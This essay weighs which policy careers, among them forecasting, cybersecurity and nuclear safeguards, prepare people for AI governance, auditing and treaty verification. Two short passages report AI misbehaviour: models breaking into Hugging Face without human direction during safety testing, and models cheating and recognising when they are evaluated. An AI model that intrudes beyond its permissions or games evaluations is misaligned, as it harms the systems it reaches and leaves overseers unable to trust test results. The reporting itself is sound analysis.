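Tetlock and colleagues suggest the specialists did better on nuclear weapons because the requirements for building a bomb follow from well-understood science, while political science offers much less help in predicting when borders will move. They think a few questions may be enough to reproduce the specialists' forecasts: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its survival is at risk, whether an alliance or treaty could calm its fears, and whether sanctions, force or economic help could make it stop. In 1997, one forecaster used this kind of reasoning to pick out India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three countries that went on to test weapons.

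This result qualifies what Kahneman and Klein say about feedback. Nobody in 1997 had made enough 25-year forecasts to learn from them, so quick feedback cannot explain the specialists' success. But Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, and the specialists could reason from knowledge that other people had already tested. A field with sound principles can therefore teach good long-range judgment without quick feedback. Engineering gave the proliferation specialists some of these principles, but people who studied secession had fewer to learn.

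The study is small, and Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge its flaws. Participants rushed their estimates, at about one country a minute, on a scale with no values between 0 and 10%. The researchers chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and the nuclear results depend on only three countries. The specialists still did better when the researchers counted only the three countries that became nuclear powers, so easy questions are a less likely explanation for their advantage, but luck is harder to rule out with so few events.

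### Disagreement about the risk of nuclear war

Predicting whether a country will build a bomb is easier to check than predicting whether anyone will use one. In 1997 the proliferation specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, compared with 13% for the other forecasters. None were used, so the specialists got better scores. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that the specialists would have scored worse than the others if a nuclear war had occurred in that period. They add that nobody can know whether the true risk between 1997 and 2022 was 5% a year or a billion times smaller. At 5% a year, the chance of getting through 25 years without a nuclear war would be 0.95²⁵, or about 28%, so the absence of one doesn't rule out a risk that high.

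A larger survey shows that informed people still disagree widely. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 experts on nuclear weapons policy for the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate. Each expert had at least five years' relevant experience, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. They also surveyed 41 "superforecasters", people whose predictions had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments, and 401 members of the public. All three groups estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045.

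| Group | Median estimate | Middle half of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| Public | 10% | 1% to 35% |

Most participants took the task seriously, and the median expert or superforecaster spent nine hours on this survey and a second one about policies. Williams and colleagues found no significant link between experts' years of experience and their estimates of the risk. Experts with more experience tended to expect less from the policies in the survey, but that could reflect better judgment or disappointment.

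Neither the superforecasters' record nor the experts' knowledge is enough to show which group is right. Williams and colleagues note that most of the evidence for such forecasters' skill comes from questions that resolve within one to six months. The survey reached few people from Russia, China or the Korean peninsula, and most respondents were academics or think-tank staff.

Reaching 2045 without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence about which estimate is correct. Suppose someone now thinks the 1% and 5% estimates are equally likely to be correct. The probability of no catastrophe is 99% under the first estimate and 95% under the second, so seeing none should raise that person's confidence in the 1% estimate from 50% to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95), or about 51%. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, raising their confidence in the 5% estimate from 50% to about 83%.

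Williams and colleagues tested forecasting skill indirectly by asking participants to guess what the median expert would say, because people who are good at this may also be good at forecasting. Superforecasters were better at guessing the experts' view on the chance of a catastrophe, and experts were better at guessing their colleagues' views on events that might happen by 2030. Neither group was clearly better overall, and Williams and colleagues say there is limited evidence that the test works for long-range questions.

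Short-range accuracy has not resolved the dispute either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. On the 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat a rule that assumes nothing will change, or one that extends the current trend. The more accurate forecasters held no consistent view on long-term risks, so their record could not show whose fears were more reasonable.

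### How soon people learn that they were wrong

Tasks in the four fields differ greatly in how soon they provide feedback. The delays below are rough estimates based on the nature of the work.

| Task | Field | What shows whether the judgment was right | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether an alarm means a break-in | Cybersecurity | Examination of the affected computers | Hours |
| Checking whether a site's records match its nuclear material | Nuclear security | Measurements, samples and later records | Months |
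| Deciding whether an AI model is safe to release | Emerging-technology policy | Accidents and misuse after release | Weeks to years |
| Predicting how far a policy will cut emissions | Climate coordination | Later emissions figures, which also depend on the economy | Years |
| Designing a treaty that will last | Nuclear security, climate coordination | Whether countries comply, cheat or leave | Decades |
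| Deterring nuclear war | Nuclear security | Only that no war has happened | None that anyone can score |

Cybersecurity has the quickest feedback, but it is one-sided. Analysts who raise a false alarm soon find out, while those who dismiss a real break-in as harmless may learn of their mistake months later or never. Security teams reduce this problem by having colleagues attack their own systems, then checking which attacks the analysts noticed. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. Measurements can show that a declared store of uranium is smaller than the records claim, but an inspector who fails to suspect a secret site may not hear about it for years.

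Kahneman and Klein's conditions also include regularity, which cybersecurity meets less well than feedback. Attackers change their methods when defenders learn to recognise them, so some of the warning signs analysts have learned will stop being useful. Uranium's physical properties stay the same, although the people who run a nuclear site may change their behaviour to deceive inspectors. Inspectors' knowledge of the material should therefore last longer, even though they get feedback more slowly.

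Treaty negotiators can be expert in one part of their job but not another. They learn within days whether another delegation will accept a proposed clause, so they can become very good at finding acceptable wording. They may not learn until after they retire whether the clause will stop a determined government from cheating. An experienced negotiator's advice on how to reach an agreement is therefore more reliable than their advice on what it should contain, unless they can draw on good research into how earlier agreements worked.

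Deterrence aims to prevent a kind of war that has not happened since 1945, and the absence of such a war could be due to sound policy or luck. Simulations can provide some practice. Tetlock and colleagues suggest using them to give forecasters fast feedback on complex systems such as battlefields. This feedback would show forecasters how well they understand the simulation, but someone would still have to establish that real leaders in a crisis behave like the simulated ones.

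Parts of emerging-technology policy have the same problem, because nobody can check a forecast about a technology that does not yet exist. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes, as a partial remedy, running frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away and tracking who is accurate. Officials in any field could do something similar on a small scale by writing down probabilities for events in the next few months and scoring them afterwards. That would give them feedback that their ordinary work lacks, though the Forecasting Research Institute's results caution against assuming that success on short-term questions carries over to long-term ones.

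### Whether officials need to predict well

An official might object that this has little to do with the job. Ministries seldom ask officials for probabilities. They want people who know the procedure, write clearly and can persuade other departments. Larrick and Feiler accept that reputation and confidence may help experts influence others, even though claims to expertise are only modestly related to performance. Officials also get good feedback on persuasion, because they quickly find out whether the lawyers will accept a paragraph or the minister will sign a letter. Someone who spends ten years on a treaty whose success nobody can judge until 2060 could still become very good at the daily work of a ministry.

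The objection is right about much of the work, especially in junior posts, and a good forecast is little use if the official can't communicate it. Williams and colleagues recall that in 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance of success for the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba at 30%. They described this to President Kennedy as "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean the odds were favourable. The invasion failed, and the military's estimate looks reasonable in hindsight. Clearer wording might have done more good than a better forecast.

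Persuasive officials still need good judgment, because most policy proposals depend on a prediction. An official who argues for surprise inspections is predicting that they will catch cheating that scheduled visits would miss. If the prediction is wrong, a persuasive official will only spread the mistake further. Judgment also matters more with seniority, as people spend less time carrying out decisions and more time choosing between options.

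Officials don't have to make every prediction themselves. In the 2022 tournament, the median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, and Tetlock and colleagues found that average forecasts were more accurate than those of most contributors. A ministry could therefore get its forecasts from a group and leave its staff to negotiate and draft. The staff would still have to recognise which questions to pass to the group instead of answering from experience. Kahneman and Klein observe that weather forecasters, engineers and others who work with clear feedback tend to refuse questions outside their competence. That habit would be useful to anyone starting work on an unfamiliar technology, but none of these studies tested whether people keep it when they change fields.

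## Criteria for a useful training ground

People take more than good judgment from one policy job to the next. A negotiator who moves to a new ministry also brings the ability to write a clear briefing, knowledge of a particular technology, and contacts who can get things done.

### Craft, subject knowledge and position

Craft is skill in the work that most policy jobs share, such as drafting a rule that inspectors can enforce, finding money for it in a budget, and building a coalition large enough to pass it. Subject knowledge is understanding a particular technology or danger, such as how engineers train an AI model or how a virus spreads. Position is whatever gives a person influence or access, such as a senior post, a security clearance or a good reputation.

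A hypothetical defence ministry official worked on computer security until 2016 and has managed budgets there ever since. She has a high-level clearance, other departments trust her, and she can get a paper to the minister within a day. Her technical knowledge is ten years out of date. If the minister asks her to set up an office that tests AI models, she will quickly find the money and the lawyers, but she can't tell whether the tests her staff propose would expose a dangerous model. A recent computer science graduate might know what to test, but he couldn't read the secret files or get a quick reply from the finance ministry.

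Colleagues can fill some of these gaps. The graduate can explain a test to the official in an afternoon, but the official can't lend the graduate her clearance. The official still needs enough subject knowledge to know when to ask for an explanation and to notice when it is wrong, so her position isn't clearly more valuable than the graduate's knowledge. *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024), which calls for more technical expertise in government, gives the example of the Boeing 737 crashes. Engineers at the US aviation regulator did not fully understand the risks of some flight-control software, so they classed it as low-risk and it escaped closer scrutiny, even though the regulator had the authority to examine it. Reuel and colleagues add that the regulator was also short of resources and under pressure from industry, so better knowledge might not have been enough.

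The US government's testing centre for AI models has the opposite weakness. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, many people consider its technical staff among the strongest in Washington, but nobody in government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to them. When the administration blocked two Anthropic models in 2026, the centre's evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision. Britain's equivalent has no direct regulatory powers either, but Transformer considers it more influential, and its chief technology officer is also the prime minister's AI adviser.

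Position is also the easiest of the three to lose. In April 2026 the White House removed the US centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. People who lose a post keep their craft and subject knowledge, although subject knowledge goes out of date and craft may need relearning in another country's system of government.

### Four problems to train for

How well a field prepares people depends on what it is preparing them for. The four target problems below differ in the work they involve and in when they will need people's skills.

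| Target problem | Typical work | Payoff date |
|---|---|---|
| A. A verified agreement between rival states on AI development | Negotiating terms, designing inspections, judging whether evidence shows cheating | Unknown |
| B. Testing, auditing or licensing AI developers inside one country | Testing models, examining company records, writing and enforcing standards | Now |
| C. Response to a fast incident, such as an AI-enabled attack or an engineered pathogen | Finding out what happened, deciding on incomplete information, directing several agencies | At any time |
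| D. A technology nobody has yet named | Noticing the problem, learning about it, setting up an office to deal with it | The 2040s |

Rivals who make an agreement need to be able to verify, by inspection or technical means, that the other side is keeping its promises. Reuel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no method existed for verifying whether somebody was training a large AI model. They mentioned computer chips that report or limit their own use as one possible solution. Nearly 30 countries have since supported a joint statement calling for independent evaluations of AI, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), but supporting a statement is a much smaller commitment than letting a rival's inspectors into a data centre.

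Fast-moving incidents have already begun. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without human direction. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that this happened during safety testing. People hired to test AI developers may therefore suddenly have to respond to an incident. That takes different skills, because they have to act before the facts are clear instead of waiting until their method is right.

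Nobody can list the tasks for an unnamed technology in advance, except those that come with any new problem. Even the basic subject knowledge may not exist yet. Someone training for it has to rely more on craft, knowledge that changes slowly, and the ability to learn a new subject.

### Auditors for six companies by the end of 2026

People are now testing and auditing AI developers. On 3 December 2026 the White House set out a timetable for six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX). According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December to monitor the safety of their models. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. By the same date, each company will aim to have an independent board committee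 meet to review whether it is keeping to the accord.

The timetable follows from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a one-page document of voluntary promises, which President Trump called "self-policing". Demand for auditors that rests on such promises could fall if companies lose interest. California has gone further. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September 2026. One sets standards for independent verification organisations, which would employ evaluators, and the other creates a register of evaluators.

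Small organisations are doing much of the work of assessing AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will assess its models and safeguards from the inside. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* says Apollo's team will have six people for four months. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Vals AI, which measures how well models perform professional tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026. Anthropic is bringing in staff from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture.

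The US government's testing centre is not growing in the same way. It received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In November it had no permanent leader, and staff had been leaving.

A company with four weeks to find an auditor will choose someone who can already do the job. People who start training now will miss this round and would do better to consider who will be hiring in 2029 or 2030. By then the first auditors will have experience, and some of them may have time to teach. If voluntary promises have become law, there should also be many more jobs.

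### Six questions to ask of a field

Six criteria cover most of what makes a field a good or bad place to train for a given target problem.

| Criterion | Test question |
|---|---|
| Task overlap | How much of the working week would go on tasks that the target problem also needs? |
| Feedback | How soon, and how clearly, would the person find out that a judgment was wrong? |
| Access | Would the job bring contacts, credentials or a clearance that open doors on the target problem? |
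| Durability | Will the knowledge still be right and useful at the payoff date? |
| Room to enter | Would the field take someone at this person's level, and would anyone have time to teach them? |
| What the person gives up | What could they earn, learn or achieve by spending the same years elsewhere? |

**Task overlap** is the everyday version of task distance. Legal 500's *Finding AI Governance Talent* (2026) describes a firm's search for consultants to check a technology company's uses of AI against the company's internal policies. The firm found only a handful of people already doing this work, so it also looked in privacy, cybersecurity, regulatory policy and data governance. Privacy professionals fitted best on paper because they already carry out impact assessments, in which they work out how a project could harm the people whose data it uses. The firm says this experience carried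 over well, although the client still trained the consultants thoroughly before they started on live cases. For someone who hopes to audit the most powerful AI models, a job in company privacy would do quite well on task overlap but badly on access, since most privacy officers never meet the people who build or test those models.

**Feedback** needs to be quick and clear, and to come from an environment regular enough to learn from, as Kahneman and Klein found. People who build tests of a model's hacking ability can see within hours whether the model completed them. But Axios reports that leading models now score so highly on routine tests that the results reveal little about them, and that EquiStamp, an evaluation company, has been asked to build a "hard mode" version of a popular test. This work therefore does well on feedback but poorly on durability, at least for anyone who learns to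 build only one kind of test. The feedback is also becoming less reliable. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models are starting to cheat more and to learn when they are being evaluated. A quick result may therefore not show how a model would behave elsewhere.

**Access** can matter even for problems that look purely technical. The US testing centre's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI provide for testing in classified environments (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). A tester without a clearance presumably could not do that work. But a job can provide access with little task overlap. A clerk who files secret documents, for example, may hold the same clearance as the analyst who writes them.

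Some kinds of access depend on goodwill. AI companies mostly choose which outside testers to let in, and Chan said testers "have to stay on their good side". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind both new laws, has heard the same from evaluators and wonders what they avoid saying to get back in. People who train in an organisation that depends on this access may learn a great deal about the models but also get into the habit of softening their criticism, which would be a serious handicap for a future regulator.

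**Durability** depends on what a person learned. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of AI chips above a certain level of performance. Within months, Nvidia was selling Chinese customers a new chip with one specification changed just enough to fall below the threshold, according to 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance*. Knowing the 2022 threshold was soon of little use, but knowing that companies redesign products to fit just under a threshold will probably help with the next technology too. How a parliament passes a budget also changes slowly, so a parliamentary clerk's job does well on durability, but it does badly on task overlap with model testing.

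Verdict's *Enterprises face technical and foundational AI skills shortages* cites a 2025 World Economic Forum report in which employers expected about 40% of workers' core skills to change between 2025 and 2030. If 40% of the remaining skills changed in every five-year period, the share left unchanged after 20 years would be 0.6⁴, or about 13%. For someone training for the 2040s, the real share is probably higher, because some skills change repeatedly while others hardly change. The 40% figure also covers all kinds of workers, and a skill that changes may still be useful. Still, it suggests that people training this far ahead should find out which parts of a job have stayed the same for decades and practise those.

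**Room to enter** is AI governance's weakest criterion. GovAI, a research organisation that trains people for the field, runs a three-month fellowship twice a year, with 60 to 70 people in each round. GovAI's *Talent Program Manager*, a job notice from autumn 2026, says the fellowship accepts about 0.5% of applicants, which implies 12,000 to 14,000 applications per round. The fellowship does well on task overlap and access, but only for the few who get in, so a sensible plan has to include a second choice.

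A field that is short of staff may still have little room for beginners. Help Net Security's *AI can’t fix cybersecurity’s hiring problem* (2026) reports a survey by SANS, a cybersecurity training company, in which employers found experienced professionals the hardest to recruit. Such a shortage can make a beginner's position worse, because the missing people are the ones who would have taught them. But the employers also ranked technical capability above work experience when choosing whom to hire, so someone who can show they know how to do the work may get in without many years in the field.

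**What the person gives up** includes money, time and what they would have learned in another job. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House committee in July 2026 that people able to test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, he wanted to bring them into government for "tours of duty". A short posting costs a well-paid engineer much less than a career in government would, but it leaves less time to learn policy work.

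The loss of pay varies widely between employers. 80,000 Hours says that AI companies pay technical staff much more than governments or think tanks do, and that the gap widens with seniority. But METR advertises basic salaries "competitive with top AI labs". A post at the US testing centre therefore does well on task overlap with auditing and badly on cost, while a post at METR may do well on both. Cost also depends more on personal circumstances than the other five criteria do. Taking a low-paid post is a smaller sacrifice for a graduate with no dependants than for a parent with a mortgage, even when both would learn the same things.

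How much each criterion matters depends on the target problem and on when the skills will be needed. Strength on one criterion can't always make up for failure on another. For example, good feedback in a field doesn't help someone who can't get into it.

### What employers say they lack

In 2023 interviews, a few people hiring for AI governance reported strong demand for policy development, which means turning a broad aim into a concrete proposal for a government or a company. They said few candidates could do it, since it requires judging whether a policy would do more good than harm and planning in detail who should do what. They also wanted technical researchers who could work on questions that nobody had clearly defined. Junior applicants, they said, often knew too few facts about law, institutions and technology, and cared too much about knowing which organisation was working on what.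 These were only their impressions, and the field has changed a great deal since.

The emphasis in 2026 is still on people who combine craft with subject knowledge. 80,000 Hours says in its current review that technical skills are scarce in policy organisations and that open roles far outnumber qualified people. Experts it consulted ranked being a "bridge" between technical and policy staff among the most useful skills. A bachelor's degree in computer science is often enough to impress in Washington, because most decision-makers are generalists who need someone to explain what a test result means. 80,000 Hours gives no vacancy count to support its claim about open roles, and it is recommending the career, so the claim warrants some caution.

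GovAI puts more stress on experience in its job notice. It writes that much of the field's greatest need is for experienced people, such as policy advisers and research managers, who often lack knowledge of AI governance and a clear way into the field. That is good news for someone who plans to spend ten years in another field first, provided that employers later recognise the experience.

Interviews suggest that AI safety employers often don't recognise skills gained in other fields. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on conversations with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter AI safety work and seven people who lead organisations or recruit for them. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, while other posts stayed empty for months. Three organisations found it hard to interpret credentials from outside the field, and nine candidates did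 not know what employers were looking for. One reader with more than 20 years in public health replied that several people had told her former government employees were too rigid for AI work. She thought this was wrong about public health, where staff regularly design responses to new problems with too little information.

The interviewees were mostly people who had responded to an earlier article on the same subject, so those with frustrating experiences may be overrepresented. Some of the rejections may also have been fair. One organisation found that candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly on trial work, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. Even so, the interviews point to a barrier that measures of task distance leave out. Applicants with useful skills from another field can be rejected because the person reading the application doesn't recognise those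 skills. Someone training in another field can reduce this risk by producing work that AI specialists can judge directly, such as a published analysis of a technical policy question.

Organisations' stated need for staff also differs from their actual hiring. In a spring 2024 survey by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, only 10 of 671 respondents said their organisation would need no more AI governance staff in the next 12 months (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, 2025). But just 8% of organisations were recruiting at the time (*AI Governance Profession Report infographic 2025*, 2025). This is partly because organisations usually began by giving the work to existing staff. Privacy teams had the main responsibility in 22% of organisations, legal and compliance teams in another 22%, and security teams in 5%.

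Most of these employers were companies checking their own use of AI, which is a much milder problem than governing a dangerous technology. But a ministry that faces an unfamiliar technology in the 2040s may also start by assigning it to the staff who seem to have the closest experience. People who want that work would then need to already work there, in a job that a manager would see as close to the new problem.

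## Nuclear security and the skill of checking rivals

An agreement between rival states on AI (problem A of the four target problems) would need people who can check whether a government is keeping a promise it has good reasons to break. Nuclear security has more practice at this than any other field. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts more than a dozen international nuclear agreements with verification requirements, compared with only two major ones in the rest of arms control since 1945. Going through one inspection step by step shows which parts of that practice would carry over to inspecting data centres.

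### One inspection, from declaration to conclusion

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their uranium and plutonium. These checks, called safeguards, track the material because it is the hardest part of a bomb to get. They are meant to detect whether a state has taken enough for one weapon, which the IAEA sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the explosive form. Critics think a bomb needs much less.

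Before inspectors travel, the government declares its nuclear sites and sends in their designs, which inspectors later compare with the buildings. Each site's operator keeps accounts of its nuclear material. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* covers the initial report of what is there, the reports of each change, and the balance for each accounting period. Inspectors then visit monthly, quarterly or yearly, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon.

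Inspectors can't measure everything precisely, so they choose items at random. In a store of 200 cans, each holding 2 kilograms of plutonium, a state that wanted 8 kilograms could empty four. The chance that an inspector misses all four is 196/200 × 195/199 × 194/198 and so on, with one fraction for each can checked. Inspectors have to check 87 cans to bring that chance below 10%, the most the IAEA accepts for its most sensitive material. An empty can is easy to spot, so a quick weighing is enough. The state could instead take a tenth of the plutonium from each of 40 cans. A quick weighing might miss such a small loss, but with 40 altered cans, 11 precise measurements are enough to meet the same limit. Inspectors therefore make many rough measurements and a few precise ones.

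Between visits, inspectors rely heavily on seals and cameras. If a seal is intact, the last count of the material behind it still holds. In 2025 the IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

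At the end of the period, the inspectors check the balance. A glossary from the U.S. Department of Energy gives the formula:

material unaccounted for = (*PB* + *X* − *Y*) − *PE*

Material unaccounted for is *PB* + *X* − *Y* − *PE*, where *PB* is what the site held at the start, *X* is what came in, *Y* is what went out and *PE* is what is there at the end. A site that starts with 500 kilograms, receives 300 and ships 350 should have 450. If the final count finds 449, one kilogram is unaccounted for. In a store of sealed cans the difference should be zero, and anything else needs investigating. In a plant that handles powders and liquids, a small difference is normal because no measurement is exact. A plant that processed 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measured it to within 0.3% would be uncertain by 24 kilograms, or three bombs' worth by the IAEA's figure. Accounts alone can't show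 whether that much is missing, so inspectors also need cameras, seals and design checks.

If the figures don't match, inspectors ask the government for an explanation, measure again and may request access to other places. The IAEA then draws a conclusion about the whole country. El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Arabic-language news report, gives the results for 2025. That year, 138 states had both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access beyond declared sites. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. In the other 63, it could conclude this only for declared material because it was still evaluating whether the state had anything undeclared.

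Undeclared sites have always been the weak point of safeguards. Baker found no case in about 50 years of a state trying to take a bomb's worth of material from a site under full safeguards. States that wanted a weapon built secret sites instead. Iraq nearly succeeded in buildings next to ones that inspectors were visiting, and outsiders learned of it only after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments created the Additional Protocol in response, but Baker finds that the IAEA still learns of suspicious places mainly through tips from national intelligence agencies. A safeguards career therefore teaches people to check a state's account of its nuclear activities very thoroughly, but gives them much less practice at finding what that account leaves out.

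### Counting chips instead of uranium

For AI, chips are the obvious thing to count, because training the most powerful models takes thousands of specialised ones and very few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Most steps of a nuclear safeguards inspection have some counterpart for chips.

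| Step in a safeguards inspection | Counterpart for AI | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| The state declares its sites and material | The state declares its data centres and chips | Good for new chips, which inspectors could follow from the factory |
| Inspectors compare the building with its design | The same, in a data centre | Feasible now |
| Inspectors count, weigh and sample | Inspectors check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips | Probably easier than with uranium |
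| Seals and cameras cover the time between visits | Cameras, and meters on power use and network traffic | Partly developed |
| Measurements show what the material is | Technical checks show what the chips have been computing | Unfinished |
| Inspectors look for undeclared sites | Inspectors look for hidden data centres | Reasonable for very large sites, poor for small ones |

Chips should be easier to count than uranium because they are separate items and don't stick to the inside of pipes, so the account should balance exactly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as something governments could do now, although it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The lack of continuous monitoring is more serious for chips than for uranium, since a data centre can switch to a forbidden task as soon as the inspectors leave.

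Hidden sites are a problem for governing AI too. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million untraced. If each were as powerful as an H100, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, they would be enough for 100 secret sites of 10,000 chips each. Satellites can usually find a site that size, because it uses about 10 megawatts of power and needs cooling equipment that looks odd on a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. In one test, a program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it.

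Baker was fairly optimistic in 2023. He argued that governments could reduce the main foreseeable difficulties to ones that nuclear arms control had already managed, if they prepared ways to check chips without exposing secrets and a modest first inspection system that they could later strengthen. He did the research mainly as a contractor for OpenAI. Koopmanschap and Barten are also confident about watching known data centres and tracking new chips, but expect the search for hidden ones to fail first. They consider only whether the technology would work, not law, cost or sovereignty, any of which could cause trouble sooner.

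### Where the comparison breaks down

Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has nothing similar for detecting harm in advance. A chip looks the same whether it is recommending films or training a banned model. Researchers have proposed some substitutes, such as repeating part of a declared computation to check the result. As a fallback, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, requires owners to switch off chips whose use inspectors can't verify, and inspectors to confirm that the chips stay off. A nuclear inspector's skills would suit that task, but designing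 the substitutes is work for computer scientists.

Physics limits how little plutonium a bomb can use, but the computing needed for a dangerous AI model falls as methods improve. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed agreements whose absolute limits on a training run range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. Any limit would have to come down over time, and each reduction would let smaller hidden sites break the agreement. Controlling chips would also leave better algorithms and data untouched. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore examines how governments could verify limits on research itself. That would be closer to the interviews that IAEA inspectors can hold under an Additional Protocol than to weighing nuclear material.

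Governments own nuclear warheads, whereas private companies build most of the leading AI models. This difference matters less for safeguards staff than for treaty negotiators. Safeguards inspectors already visit commercial plants, and industries with a technological lead have long worried that inspectors would steal their secrets. Arms-control negotiators, however, are used to dealing with defence ministries. In AI negotiations, the people who know what an inspection would reveal, and who would object to it most strongly, would often work for companies.

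### Persuading a rival to open the door

The Soviet Union refused inspections in the first arms-limitation agreements of the 1970s because it feared spying, so each side relied on satellites and other remote monitoring. Later treaties allowed inspections but limited what inspectors could see. Under New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, the host put a soft cover over the front of an opened missile so that inspectors could count the warheads without seeing their design. Under two earlier treaties, about 30 foreign monitors lived beside a missile factory and examined large loads as they left, but never went inside.

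Both arrangements let inspectors confirm one fact and learn nothing else. An AI treaty would have to do the same, for instance by letting inspectors confirm that no model trained at a data centre exceeds the limit, without revealing the models.

Baker's history has other practical lessons. Governments insisted on advance notice of inspections partly because their own escorts did not always have access to the buildings. New START required both sides to share missile-test data because some senators wanted it, although the chief US negotiator thought it unnecessary. The IAEA could adopt new inspection equipment by majority vote, but each country's parliament had to approve wider access, which took years longer. This last point would be useful to someone drafting an AI treaty, since the inspection equipment will need frequent changes.

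### Warheads and accidents

*Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) distinguishes safeguards from nuclear security in the narrow sense (preventing theft and sabotage) and from safety (preventing accidents). People who secure warheads learn to plan for determined thieves, including their own colleagues. AI companies face similar threats to their model files, but a thief can copy a file and leave the original in place, which is impossible with a warhead. The habit of suspecting insiders carries over better than knowledge of fences, guards and locks.

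Accident planning may be more useful. Investigators of the Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima accidents found a combination of technical, human and organisational faults. At Fukushima, engineers had settled the height of the sea wall and the position of the emergency generators before construction began, decades before the 2011 tsunami. Nuclear regulators also use safety cases, in which a company sets out its evidence that a plant is safe enough to run. Britain's AI institute has explored the same method for advanced AI models. Someone who has spent years finding flaws in reactor safety cases would bring a useful habit to auditing AI developers, but would have to learn from scratch how AI models fail. Engineers understand most of the ways a reactor can go wrong, and nobody yet understands AI models that well.

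### An IAEA for AI

In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and two colleagues proposed an international body for the most powerful AI, modelled on the IAEA. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is much more detailed and includes a body to inspect chips. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) collects critics' objections that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect, changes quickly and depends heavily on private firms. Supporters can reply that the agency could monitor only the largest collections of chips, much as the IAEA tracks uranium but not the electricity that reactors make from it. This reply is reasonable as long as dangerous models need large collections of chips.

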